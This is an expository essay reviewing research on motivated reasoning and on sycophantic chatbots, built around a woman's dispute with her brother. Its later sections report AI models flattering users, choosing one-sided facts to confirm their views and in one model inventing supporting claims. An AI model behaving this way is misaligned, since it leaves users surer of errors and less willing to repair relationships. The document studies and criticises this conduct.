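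Philosophers and psychologists have since argued that even this polarization can be rational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, showed that it can follow from Bayesian updating when people differ in their background assumptions. If supporters already believed that criminologists were biased against the death penalty, they would treat a finding that it deters crime as strong evidence and a finding that it doesn't as weak evidence. Opponents might assume the reverse bias. Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), pointed out that people who examine an unwelcome study more closely often find real flaws in it, and that it would be odd to ignore those flaws.

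Both defences have limits. The assumption that criminologists are biased is a defence only if people held it before they saw the results, rather than adopting it to explain a result away. Real flaws are good reasons to doubt a study, but people who look for flaws in only one of the two studies get a sample no fairer than the woman's reasons for her own side.

### Numeracy and political bias

If people use their reasoning to defend what they already believe, better reasoners should be better at defending it. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. They first measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then showed everyone a table of results from an invented study. In one version the study was about a cream for skin rashes:

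| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The data suggest that the cream did harm, because 75% of the people who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. At a glance it seems to work, because 223 is the largest of the four numbers. Swapping the column headings reverses the correct answer. Other participants saw the same numbers as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with crime going down or up. Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer.

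Among those in the top tenth for numeracy, 75% interpreted the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% did so when the table was about guns. Numeracy helped people with the gun table mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives disagreed most when they were good with numbers. Kahan and colleagues think numerate people do the arithmetic only when they dislike their first impression of the result.

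This would be a serious warning for AI-assisted deliberation, since anything that made users reason better would also make them better at defending their side. But most later tests do not support the finding. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one successful independent replication, from Australia, against six failures and three mixed results. One of the mixed results is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), which *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) calls an unsuccessful replication. The Persson study did reproduce the finding that people do worse on a political version of the problem than on a neutral one, according to *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025).

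Kahan's side has contested some of these failed replications. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), ran a guest post questioning whether an early attempt by Ballarini and Sloman was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters have also argued that small convenience samples could miss the effect. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, more than twice the size of the original, after one of the original authors confirmed it would be suitable. They used the original numbers and covered gun control and four other divisive topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the less numerate half showed more bias, though the difference between the halves could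 be due to chance.

Numeracy is a lasting trait, and clever people may differ from others in many ways, so these studies are weak evidence about what happens when someone thinks harder on a particular occasion. Strömbäck and colleagues varied the time people had to think. About 1,200 Swedes interpreted tables on refugees and crime and on gender quotas and company profits, with either a 45-second limit or no limit. Participants favoured answers that fitted their outlook by 13 or 14 percentage points, and time pressure made no difference. The typical response took 32 seconds with the limit and 56 without it, so the extra thinking time was small compared with an evening spent talking to a chatbot. Numeracy reduced the bias on refugees but increased it on gender quotas.

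Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, gave each participant two invented studies with opposite results on whether stricter rules reduce carbon emissions. This let them distinguish favouring one's own side from failing to notice that the studies disagreed. In samples of 556 and 1,198 people from the United Kingdom, more numerate participants were better at noticing the disagreement but favoured their own side as much as anyone else. People who enjoy thinking also favoured their own side as much as others did. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found that reasoning ability went with beliefs closer to the science on a range of controversial issues, with very little sign of motivated reasoning.

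On the whole, people who reason well get more answers right without becoming more partisan, but they are still not impartial. Part of the remaining bias may come from the difficulty of the problem. Gustafsson and colleagues gave people a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, whereas showing the percentages reduced it substantially. People seem to fall back on their beliefs when the evidence is hard to read, but to accept an unwelcome answer when it is plain. A chatbot can work out percentages, but no similar calculation would tell the woman whether she wronged her brother. The closest she could get to plain evidence would be something like his old message, in his own words.

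### Order effects in professional philosophers

Moral philosophers have thought harder about moral problems than almost anyone else, so if long practice at reflection made moral judgement reliable, their judgements should be reliable. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities on pairs of moral dilemmas, and varied the order within each pair. One dilemma is whether someone may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and another is whether someone may push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge the diversion more harshly.

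The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected whether they later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine that harm one intends as a means is worse than harm one merely foresees. The philosophers apparently adjusted their principles to fit verdicts that depended partly on the order.

For their 2015 study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect of the order in which cases were presented, or the effect of describing the same outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these issues were as susceptible as the rest. Those who said they had held a stable opinion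 beforehand were equally susceptible, so their answers were evidently less stable than they thought.

Order effects matter for a Socratic assistant that tests a user's view against similar cases, because it has to present some case first. If it asks the woman about a brother who has not called in ten years and then about her own brother, she may reach a different verdict than if it had started with a brother who visits every week. She might also adopt a principle about what absent relatives are owed and apply it for years. Like other arbitrary influences, order effects do not show which verdicts were wrong.

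### Where reflection changes moral judgement

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) reported more encouraging results in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*. In one experiment, some participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test before judging moral dilemmas. Each question in the test has a tempting wrong answer, so people have to check their first thought. Those who did well on it then made more utilitarian judgements, meaning they more often approved of harming one person to save several. Reflection seems to have changed their judgements, but it improved them only if utilitarian answers are better, which philosophers dispute.

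Their other experiment avoids this problem by varying the quality of the arguments. Participants read about a brother and sister who secretly have consensual sex, using contraception, and then read an argument in their defence. The strong argument was that people feel disgust at incest because it used to lead to birth defects, which contraception prevents in this case. The weak argument was that such acts increase the amount of love in the world. The two arguments were about equally persuasive when participants had to answer immediately, but the strong one was more persuasive when they had two minutes to think. Extra time made people more responsive to the quality of an argument, as defenders of moral deliberation would hope.

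These findings are compatible with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's. Participants in the incest study read someone else's argument, which most had probably never considered. The philosophers had nothing new to consider, and they could not see the influence on their thinking that they needed to correct. Time seems to help when people have an outside reason to evaluate. When they have only their first reaction and the thoughts it prompts, more time may just produce more thoughts of the same kind. However, the incest study used a single scenario about strangers, so participants had much less reason to resist the argument than the woman would have to resist a defence of her brother.

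### Reasoning alone and with other people

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered a general explanation of this contrast in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). In their view, reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. A persuader needs arguments for only one side and can leave the objections to the listener, so people are biased when they produce arguments and undemanding about their quality. Listeners are more careful because they risk being misled. Someone who reasons alone has no listener to raise objections, and so tends to accumulate supporting reasons and become overconfident.

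Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested the claim about carefulness in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), using the choice-blindness trick. Participants solved logical problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was secretly their own. Of those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong. People can evidently spot some of their own mistakes if they think someone else made them.

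Groups benefit from this division of labour. In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, people must decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that about one in ten students solved it alone, compared with about three quarters of small groups. Mercier argued in *What Good Is Moral Reasoning?* (2011) that discussion also improves moral judgement, and the incest study gives this some support. But a group member who solves the puzzle can prove the answer to the others, and nobody can prove a moral conclusion that way, so a good moral argument is less certain to persuade the group.

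The theory also requires disagreement. Mercier and Sperber expect people who already agree to give each other more arguments for the same side and become more extreme, much as a person does when reasoning alone. So a conversation partner is not enough to protect the woman from her own bias. She would gain most if the partner raised something she had not considered and she judged it as critically as she would a stranger's argument.

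## How an agreeing AI can make a rational user certain of an error

A chatbot could easily raise something that the woman in the care-home example has not considered, but whether this helps her depends on how the chatbot chooses what to raise. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning that they agree with, validate or flatter users more than is warranted. One way they can do this is by giving a user new reasons for what she already thinks. In two mathematical models from 2026, such reasons can make a user certain of something false even if she has no wish to be proved right and updates her beliefs correctly, given what she assumes about the chatbot.

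### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths model a user who is unsure which of several hypotheses is true. She has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h|d₀). She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h*, and it replies with a new piece of evidence, d₁. An unbiased chatbot would draw d₁ from the world, whatever she had said. A sycophantic one draws it from p(d|h*), the evidence one would expect to see if h* were true. Either way, she assumes that it comes from the world and applies Bayes' rule:

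p(h|d₀,d₁) = p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) / p(d₁|d₀)

The denominator is how likely she thought d₁ was before she saw it. She gets closer to the truth as evidence from an unbiased chatbot accumulates, as long as the truth is among her hypotheses. A sycophantic chatbot makes each user more certain, but the average belief across many such users does not change.

To see why, imagine 150 women in the same situation, each 60% sure that she did not wrong her brother. In the model, people voice each view as often as they believe it, so 90 of the women tell the chatbot that they did not wrong him and 60 say that they did. Suppose that if a woman did not wrong her brother, two thirds of the considerations that turn up favour her, and if she did, only one third do. The chatbot offers considerations in the proportion that fits whichever view she voiced.

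| View the user voices | Users | Hear a point in their favour | Hear a point against themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I did not wrong him" | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| "I wronged him" | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 80 | 70 |

A point in a woman's favour doubles her odds from 1.5 (60%) to 3 (75%). A point against her halves them to 0.75 (about 43%). With 80 women at 75% and 70 at about 43%, the average is still 60%.

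The general proof works the same way. The chatbot draws its evidence from h*, and users draw h* from their own beliefs, so across users each possible d₁ occurs with probability p(d₁|d₀). Averaging the new beliefs means multiplying each by that probability, which cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule and leaves p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀), summed over all possible replies. Given h, the probabilities of those replies add up to 1, so the sum is p(h|d₀), the belief the users started with. The cancellation also means that the replies follow exactly the pattern users would expect from an honest source, so users can't tell from the replies that the chatbot isn't one.

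Over further rounds, the women's beliefs diverge. A woman whose confidence in one view has risen to 75% is more likely to voice that view next time and to get support for it. Eventually about 90 of them are almost certain they did no wrong, and about 60 are almost certain they did. One of these groups is therefore almost certain of an error, although none of the women has learned anything about her brother. The Martingale Score that He and colleagues proposed would not detect this, because it measures predictable changes in belief and the average change here is zero.

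The average stays the same only because some users state the view they think less likely. Real users presumably tend to state the view they favour. If all 150 women said they had done nothing wrong, their average would rise to about 64% after one reply.

### Five points in her favour

Now suppose the woman tells a chatbot that she thinks she did nothing wrong, and it offers five points in her favour, such as that she did most of the caring and that the home had only one free place. She treats each point as twice as likely to come up if she is right as if she is wrong. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48, which takes her confidence from 60% to 98%.

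She should ask how much more likely the chatbot was to produce this list if she is right than if she is wrong. If it would have found five such points either way, the list is not evidence for her view, and she should stay at 60%. If it would always have found five when she was right, but only half the time when she was wrong, her odds should double to 3, or 75%. Even if all five points are true, she would be wrong to treat them as a fair sample. She could make the same mistake with a one-sided search of her own memory, but a chatbot can supply more points with less effort, and she doesn't see what it left out.

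Many people do make this mistake. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports experiments in which some participants corrected completely for how their information had been selected, while many formed beliefs as if the information they had not seen did not exist. Enke was concerned with news sources that share information close to their audience's beliefs, and a sycophantic chatbot can select information in the same way for each user.

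The calculation assumes that moral considerations behave like evidence, so that some are more likely to come up if one answer is true than if the other is. This assumption fits facts, such as whether her brother had asked to be left out of decisions, better than it fits principles. If the chatbot suggests that whoever does the caring may decide where a parent lives, the woman can judge whether that principle is sound regardless of why the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot can still mislead her by leaving out principles that count against her. The calculation also treats the five points as independent. If they all rest on her having done most of the work, they should count roughly as one, and even an unbiased source would justify only 75% confidence.

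### The number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with the 2-4-6 puzzle described earlier, where the rule was three even numbers. Everyone saw the same sequence in the first of three rounds, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 chose the other two. The researchers randomly varied how it chose them. If someone guessed that the numbers go up by two, a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. In the random condition, the sequences came from a fixed list of even numbers, which corresponds to unbiased sampling in their model. For another group, the chatbot had no instructions about choosing sequences.

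| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To disconfirm the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Unmodified chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the unmodified chatbot became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them had the wrong rule. Those who saw random sequences became much less confident, mostly with good reason, since about 70% of them also failed to find the right rule. The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming conditions could be due to chance (p = 0.143), but the difference in confidence was large, even among people who never found the rule. Uneven dropout somewhat complicates the comparison of confidence, because 16% of the random group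 gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group.

A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically, but not told which sequences to show. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, so warmth did not make people do worse than with the ordinary chatbot. This suggests that which evidence a chatbot selects can do more harm than its praise. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a preprint with a similar result, in which one-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain.

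Batista and Griffiths note that they did not test political or social beliefs, where people may be harder to persuade or chatbots may be more likely to avoid giving offense. Experiments on users' own disputes are closer to the woman's case.

### How true facts can produce a false belief

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to explain reports of people becoming dangerously sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. They simulated a user who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

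1. The user voices one of the two views, choosing each as often as she currently believes it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever best supports the view she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
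4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot had picked at random.

If a user doubts that vaccines are safe, and the day's news includes a reassuring study and a child's severe allergic reaction, a sycophantic AI might mention only the allergic reaction. Or it might claim that the study found a danger.

Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as growing confidence in the false claim, and a catastrophic spiral as reaching 99% confidence in it within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common even when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, they happened in half of the conversations. A chatbot that made up facts without regard to the user's view caused fewer catastrophic spirals, so false information alone does not explain the result.

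Banning false statements reduces the number of spirals but does not eliminate them, because the chatbot can still choose which truth to tell. If a user is almost sure of a false claim and voices it every time, an impartial chatbot would give her a fact supporting it 40% of the time, and she would drift back towards the truth. A truthful but fully sycophantic chatbot can give her such a fact whenever at least one of the two available facts supports the claim, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). She then drifts further into error without hearing anything false. Once about 42% of replies are sycophantic, more than half the facts she hears support the false claim. Drawing on a 2025 study, Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate that 50 to 70% of leading models' replies are sycophantic.

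Warning the user helps more, but it isn't a complete fix either. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user who knew how a sycophantic chatbot chose its replies, but not how often it did so. She judged from the conversation both how sycophantic it was and which claim was true. When nearly all of its replies were sycophantic, she soon noticed, discounted them and stayed undecided. Moderate sycophancy was harder to spot, and when up to half of the replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Also banning false statements did not solve the problem. A sycophantic chatbot that stuck to the truth misled this user more effectively than one that invented facts, probably because it left fewer signs. The researchers compare her to a judge who knows a prosecutor's strategy but can still be led by it to convict more often.

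Her errors differ from the unsuspecting user's, though. If she has the right expectations about how common each level of sycophancy is, correct updating guarantees that when she reaches 99% confidence, she will on average be right at least 99% of the time. She is sometimes wrong through bad luck, but her reasons justify her confidence, so this is not entrenchment. The unsuspecting user's confidence is unjustified because it rests on a false belief about where her evidence comes from. In that respect the paper's title is a little misleading, because ideal reasoning fails badly only when it starts from a false assumption about the chatbot.

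Real people may not use a warning as well as the informed user does. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested three labels with 2,610 participants. The strongest label warned about sycophancy and its effects on relationships and well-being. Labels changed how people saw the AI and made them less dependent on it, but did not reduce its influence on them.

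### An experiment in which sycophantic advice brought people together

Sycophantic advice should push people who lean in opposite directions further apart if they take it at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with about 1,500 Americans. Each participant faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how much of three dollars to give a stranger, how to invest $1,000 and how much tax someone owes. After participants said which way they were leaning, the researchers randomly assigned them, for each decision, to decide without a chat, to talk for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary consumer products, or to talk with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

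Both chatbots were sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary one raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the other. Without a chat, the decisions of people with opposite leanings were about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot still narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, while the more sycophantic one left it about the same. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

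Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot gave people useful information and that people allowed for its slant. In their model, two users with opposite leanings consult an AI that has its own estimate of the best answer. It shifts its advice by an amount β towards each user's leaning. Both users expect a shift of β̄ and subtract it. The gap between them then changes by

w [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

where Δμ is the gap they started with and w is the weight they give to the advice, between 0 and 1. If the slant is what they expected, β − β̄ is zero and both move towards the same estimate. Only unexpected slant pushes them apart. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less (by 0.26 against 0.10 standard deviations), as one would expect if they had learned to discount its agreement.

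This is good evidence against assuming that people believe whatever a sycophantic chatbot tells them, but the results on certainty are less reassuring. The more sycophantic chatbot pushed people with opposite leanings 0.12 standard deviations further apart in their confidence that the right answer lay on their own side, although their decisions had not moved apart. Both chatbots also made people surer that they had made the best decision. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the extra certainty was justified. On the other 23 tasks, nobody can check whether the extra certainty was justified, and the more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty more than the ordinary one did (by 0.20, compared with 0.13).

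The result also may not apply to the woman's question. In the moral tasks alone, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.07 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the moral tasks and the others. None of the tasks asked participants to judge something they had done to a relative. The explanation also depends on the AI having information of its own. A chatbot can work out a tax bill whatever answer the user favors, but it knows only what the woman has told it about her brother.

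### What the models leave out

Both the biased-sampling model and the spiralling model leave out evidence from outside the conversation. The woman could ring the aunt who knows her brother's side of the story. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a mathematical study, suggests that this could work, since it found that strong and authentic outside evidence can reverse a belief distorted by sycophancy. But people may not look for such evidence. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models users who mostly check answers that surprise them. Because they check answers close to their existing beliefs less often, the AI does best by tilting its answers towards those beliefs. The woman is more likely to ring her aunt if the chatbot says she wronged her brother than if it says she did not, so a mistake in her favour is more likely to survive.

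The chatbots in both models also respond only to the user's latest view, so if she changes her mind, they immediately support the new one. Real chatbots may be slower to follow. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A user's delusional message made a delusional reply much more likely, but this influence faded quickly. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. If this also happens in ordinary moral conversations, the woman's first account could shape the replies she gets even after she has begun to doubt it. But the data come from people with severe problems, many of whom felt that chatbots had harmed them. The analysis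 also shows only which messages tend to follow which, not what would have happened with a different chatbot.

Finally, the models treat what the user says as a guess, although it may contain information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that an AI should sometimes revise its answer because of what a user tells it. If the woman reports that her brother ignored six messages about their mother, a chatbot has good reason to see her decision more favourably. But she already knew about the messages, so this doesn't give her a reason to become surer. Its agreement should raise her confidence only if the chatbot has noticed something in her account that she had missed, and would have been just as ready to point out something that counted against her.

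## What chatbots that take the user's side do to moral and political judgement

People who discuss a quarrel with a chatbot that takes their side become more certain that they were right, and less willing to apologise, than people whose chatbot criticises them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in three experiments with 2,405 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They also measured how often eleven AI models sided with users without being told to. Some of the details below come from their earlier version of the paper (2025), which has the same title.

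### How often chatbots side with users

Cheng and colleagues gave the models 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which forum users had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models gave a verdict of not at fault for 51% of these posts. In one post, someone had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. Forum users replied that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o's reply described the intention to clean up as commendable.

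On the general requests, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned in about 87% of the replies that took a clear side, compared with 39% for human replies. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The paper describes the gap as 48% more, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* similarly reported that chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to affirm users. The comparison leaves out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority for every model and for humans. As a share of all replies, two of the eleven models endorsed users slightly less often than humans did.

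The 51% figure alone can't distinguish bias towards the user from poor judgement. The researchers chose only posts with a guilty verdict, so the human rate is zero by design, and a coin flip would score 50%. To tell the two apart, one has to ask the same model about the same quarrel from the other side.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, pairing each post with a version told by the other party. In one pair, a fifteen-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other version the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. Klem and Peters call a model morally sycophantic if it clears both people. Random answers would clear both in 25% of pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both in 43% of pairs through the consumer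 app and in 82.3% through the programming interface that developers use. Such a model would probably tell the woman in the care-home example that she did not wrong her brother, and tell him that he was right to be angry. However, the models had to answer "at fault" or "not at fault", so clearing both people could also mean a judgement that neither had done much wrong.

DeepSeek's result on these pairs was an exception. Across the four products Klem and Peters tested, including ChatGPT and Claude, the apps were generally more sycophantic than the programming interfaces: more likely to validate users, soften criticism or accept a user's description of events. In the largest difference, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times higher in the app. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies had mainly used programming interfaces, so published rates of sycophancy may understate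 what ordinary users encounter.

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced, so 51% is not a current rate. But newer models still lean towards the user. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment on everyday decisions to 102 further models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model, on average, raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and this lean has shown no significant trend since 2024.

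Models have become better at resisting plain factual error. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested small and mid-sized models from OpenAI and Anthropic on, among other things, whether they accept false premises or retract correct answers under pressure. The sycophancy rate was zero in 22 of 24 results. Yet on ten open-ended personal questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user 80% of the time when using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while human replies did so 30% of the time. Ten questions is a very small sample, but the contrast makes sense because developers can check a model's factual claims more easily than its judgement of a family quarrel.

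Longer conversations put more pressure on a model. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed eight widely used models over five exchanges, for example by repeating a request or citing personal experience. The models tended either to give in or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. Pulipaka and colleagues score these failures separately, because acknowledging a feeling is different from endorsing a judgement. A chatbot can tell the woman that caring for her mother alone sounds exhausting without telling her that she was right to leave her brother out. Pulipaka and colleagues object that the benchmark Klem and Peters adapted can count such warmth as sycophancy. This objection applies to the benchmark's measure of validation, but not to the paired verdicts.

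### Imagined and real quarrels

In their first two experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had written one of four forum posts. In one post, a man tells his parents and then his siblings at a family Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the day. The forum had judged all four posters to be at fault, and GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read either a reply that defended them or one that agreed with the forum. They then rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

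For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 800 people who remembered a conflict from their own lives that was very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Participants discussed their conflict for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Both versions were polite and empathetic.

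The table shows how far the average ratings of people with the agreeing AI differed from those of people with the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt rightness | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

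We can estimate where people ended up from the percentage changes in the paper. In the first experiment, felt rightness averaged about 3.3 with the critical reply and 5.3 with the agreeing one, on opposite sides of the midpoint. In the live chats, the averages were about 4.2 and 5.2, so even people who had received eight rounds of criticism did not, on average, conclude that they had been in the wrong. The effect was smaller there, probably because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read, and have usually formed an opinion already.

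Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody sent the letters.

These judgements did not depend on whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, or on whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it, although they trusted the supposed person more. The effects also held after the researchers allowed for age, personality and attitudes to AI. The content of the chatbot's reply seems to have mattered more than its warmth, as in the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used.

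The agreeing chatbot brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, according to the 2025 version, and it mentioned the other person less often than the critical chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this focuses users on themselves and so makes them less willing to repair the relationship. Their analysis was exploratory, and it can't separate the effect of leaving out the other person from the effect of the verdict, because the two occurred together. Still, the omission fits the formal account of how selected evidence makes users certain.

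### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three similar experiments on politics, with 3,285 Americans. In the first, 1,083 people rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. For three groups, the researchers had told the chatbot to affirm the participant's view, to question it, or to talk about an unrelated topic, owning dogs and cats. A fourth group used GPT-4o without special instructions. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

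The chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the ones that disagreed made them less so. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that agreement raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while disagreement lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group. These changes are small, as one would expect after a brief chat on subjects that most people have heard argued for years. Certainty rose more than extremity, so a study that recorded only people's positions would have missed part of the effect.

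GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. The same model had readily defended people who wrote forum posts, so its behaviour may differ between politics and private life. Developers have much more reason to keep a chatbot from taking sides on abortion than from taking a user's side against her brother. A short political chat may also reveal too little about a user's views for a default chatbot to mirror them. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. An assistant with access to months of a user's conversations could therefore behave differently from one in its first conversation with a participant.

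The third experiment separated facts from validation. PsyPost's report on this research gave one-sided facts as the main reason attitudes changed. Iyer adds that when chatbots offered no facts, agreeing and disagreeing ones did not differ in their effect on how extreme users' attitudes were. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, so a user could like a chatbot for its praise while its choice of facts changes her opinion.

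### Why agreement seems fair

Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first experiment and the live chats, they also trusted the agreeing AI 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In written comments after the live chats, 7% of people with the agreeing AI and 8% of those with the critical one described their AI as objective, so people did not seem to notice when the AI had been told to take their side.

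A person can arrive at this mistake by sensible reasoning. The woman has no list of right answers for checking what a chatbot says about her duty to her brother, so she has to judge the chatbot partly by whether its conclusions seem right. If she already thinks she did nothing wrong, a chatbot that agrees will seem competent to her and one that disagrees will seem biased. As with the death penalty studies, it would be a mistake to then count the chatbot's agreement as new evidence that she was right. In the experiment that varied the label, agreement had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

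A neutral tone may make an AI's bias harder to spot. Participants in research by Sun and Wang often found an AI more authentic when it subtly adjusted its stance to theirs, according to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but find it much harder to notice an AI adapting its opinions while keeping a neutral tone. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the study was about self-driving cars, and that agreement without flattery increased participants' trust but hardly changed their attitudes. So people can come to trust an agreeing AI more without changing their opinions much, at least on a subject that is not personal.

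### From users' preferences to training

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so users' preferences can influence later models, and training can exaggerate those preferences. In a common method, raters compare two replies to the same message, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally well-written replies to users who were at fault. One reply in each pair agrees with the user and the other criticises them, and raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time. The second model learns to score agreement higher. A chatbot trained hard for high scores might then agree nearly every time, even though raters preferred criticism in 40% of the pairs.

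Cheng and colleagues think that this has probably happened already. They also argue that market forces alone are unlikely to correct it, because people return to a chatbot that agrees with them and companies therefore have little reason to change it. Filtering the training data does not reliably help. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic, and say that no fix at the training stage is yet established.

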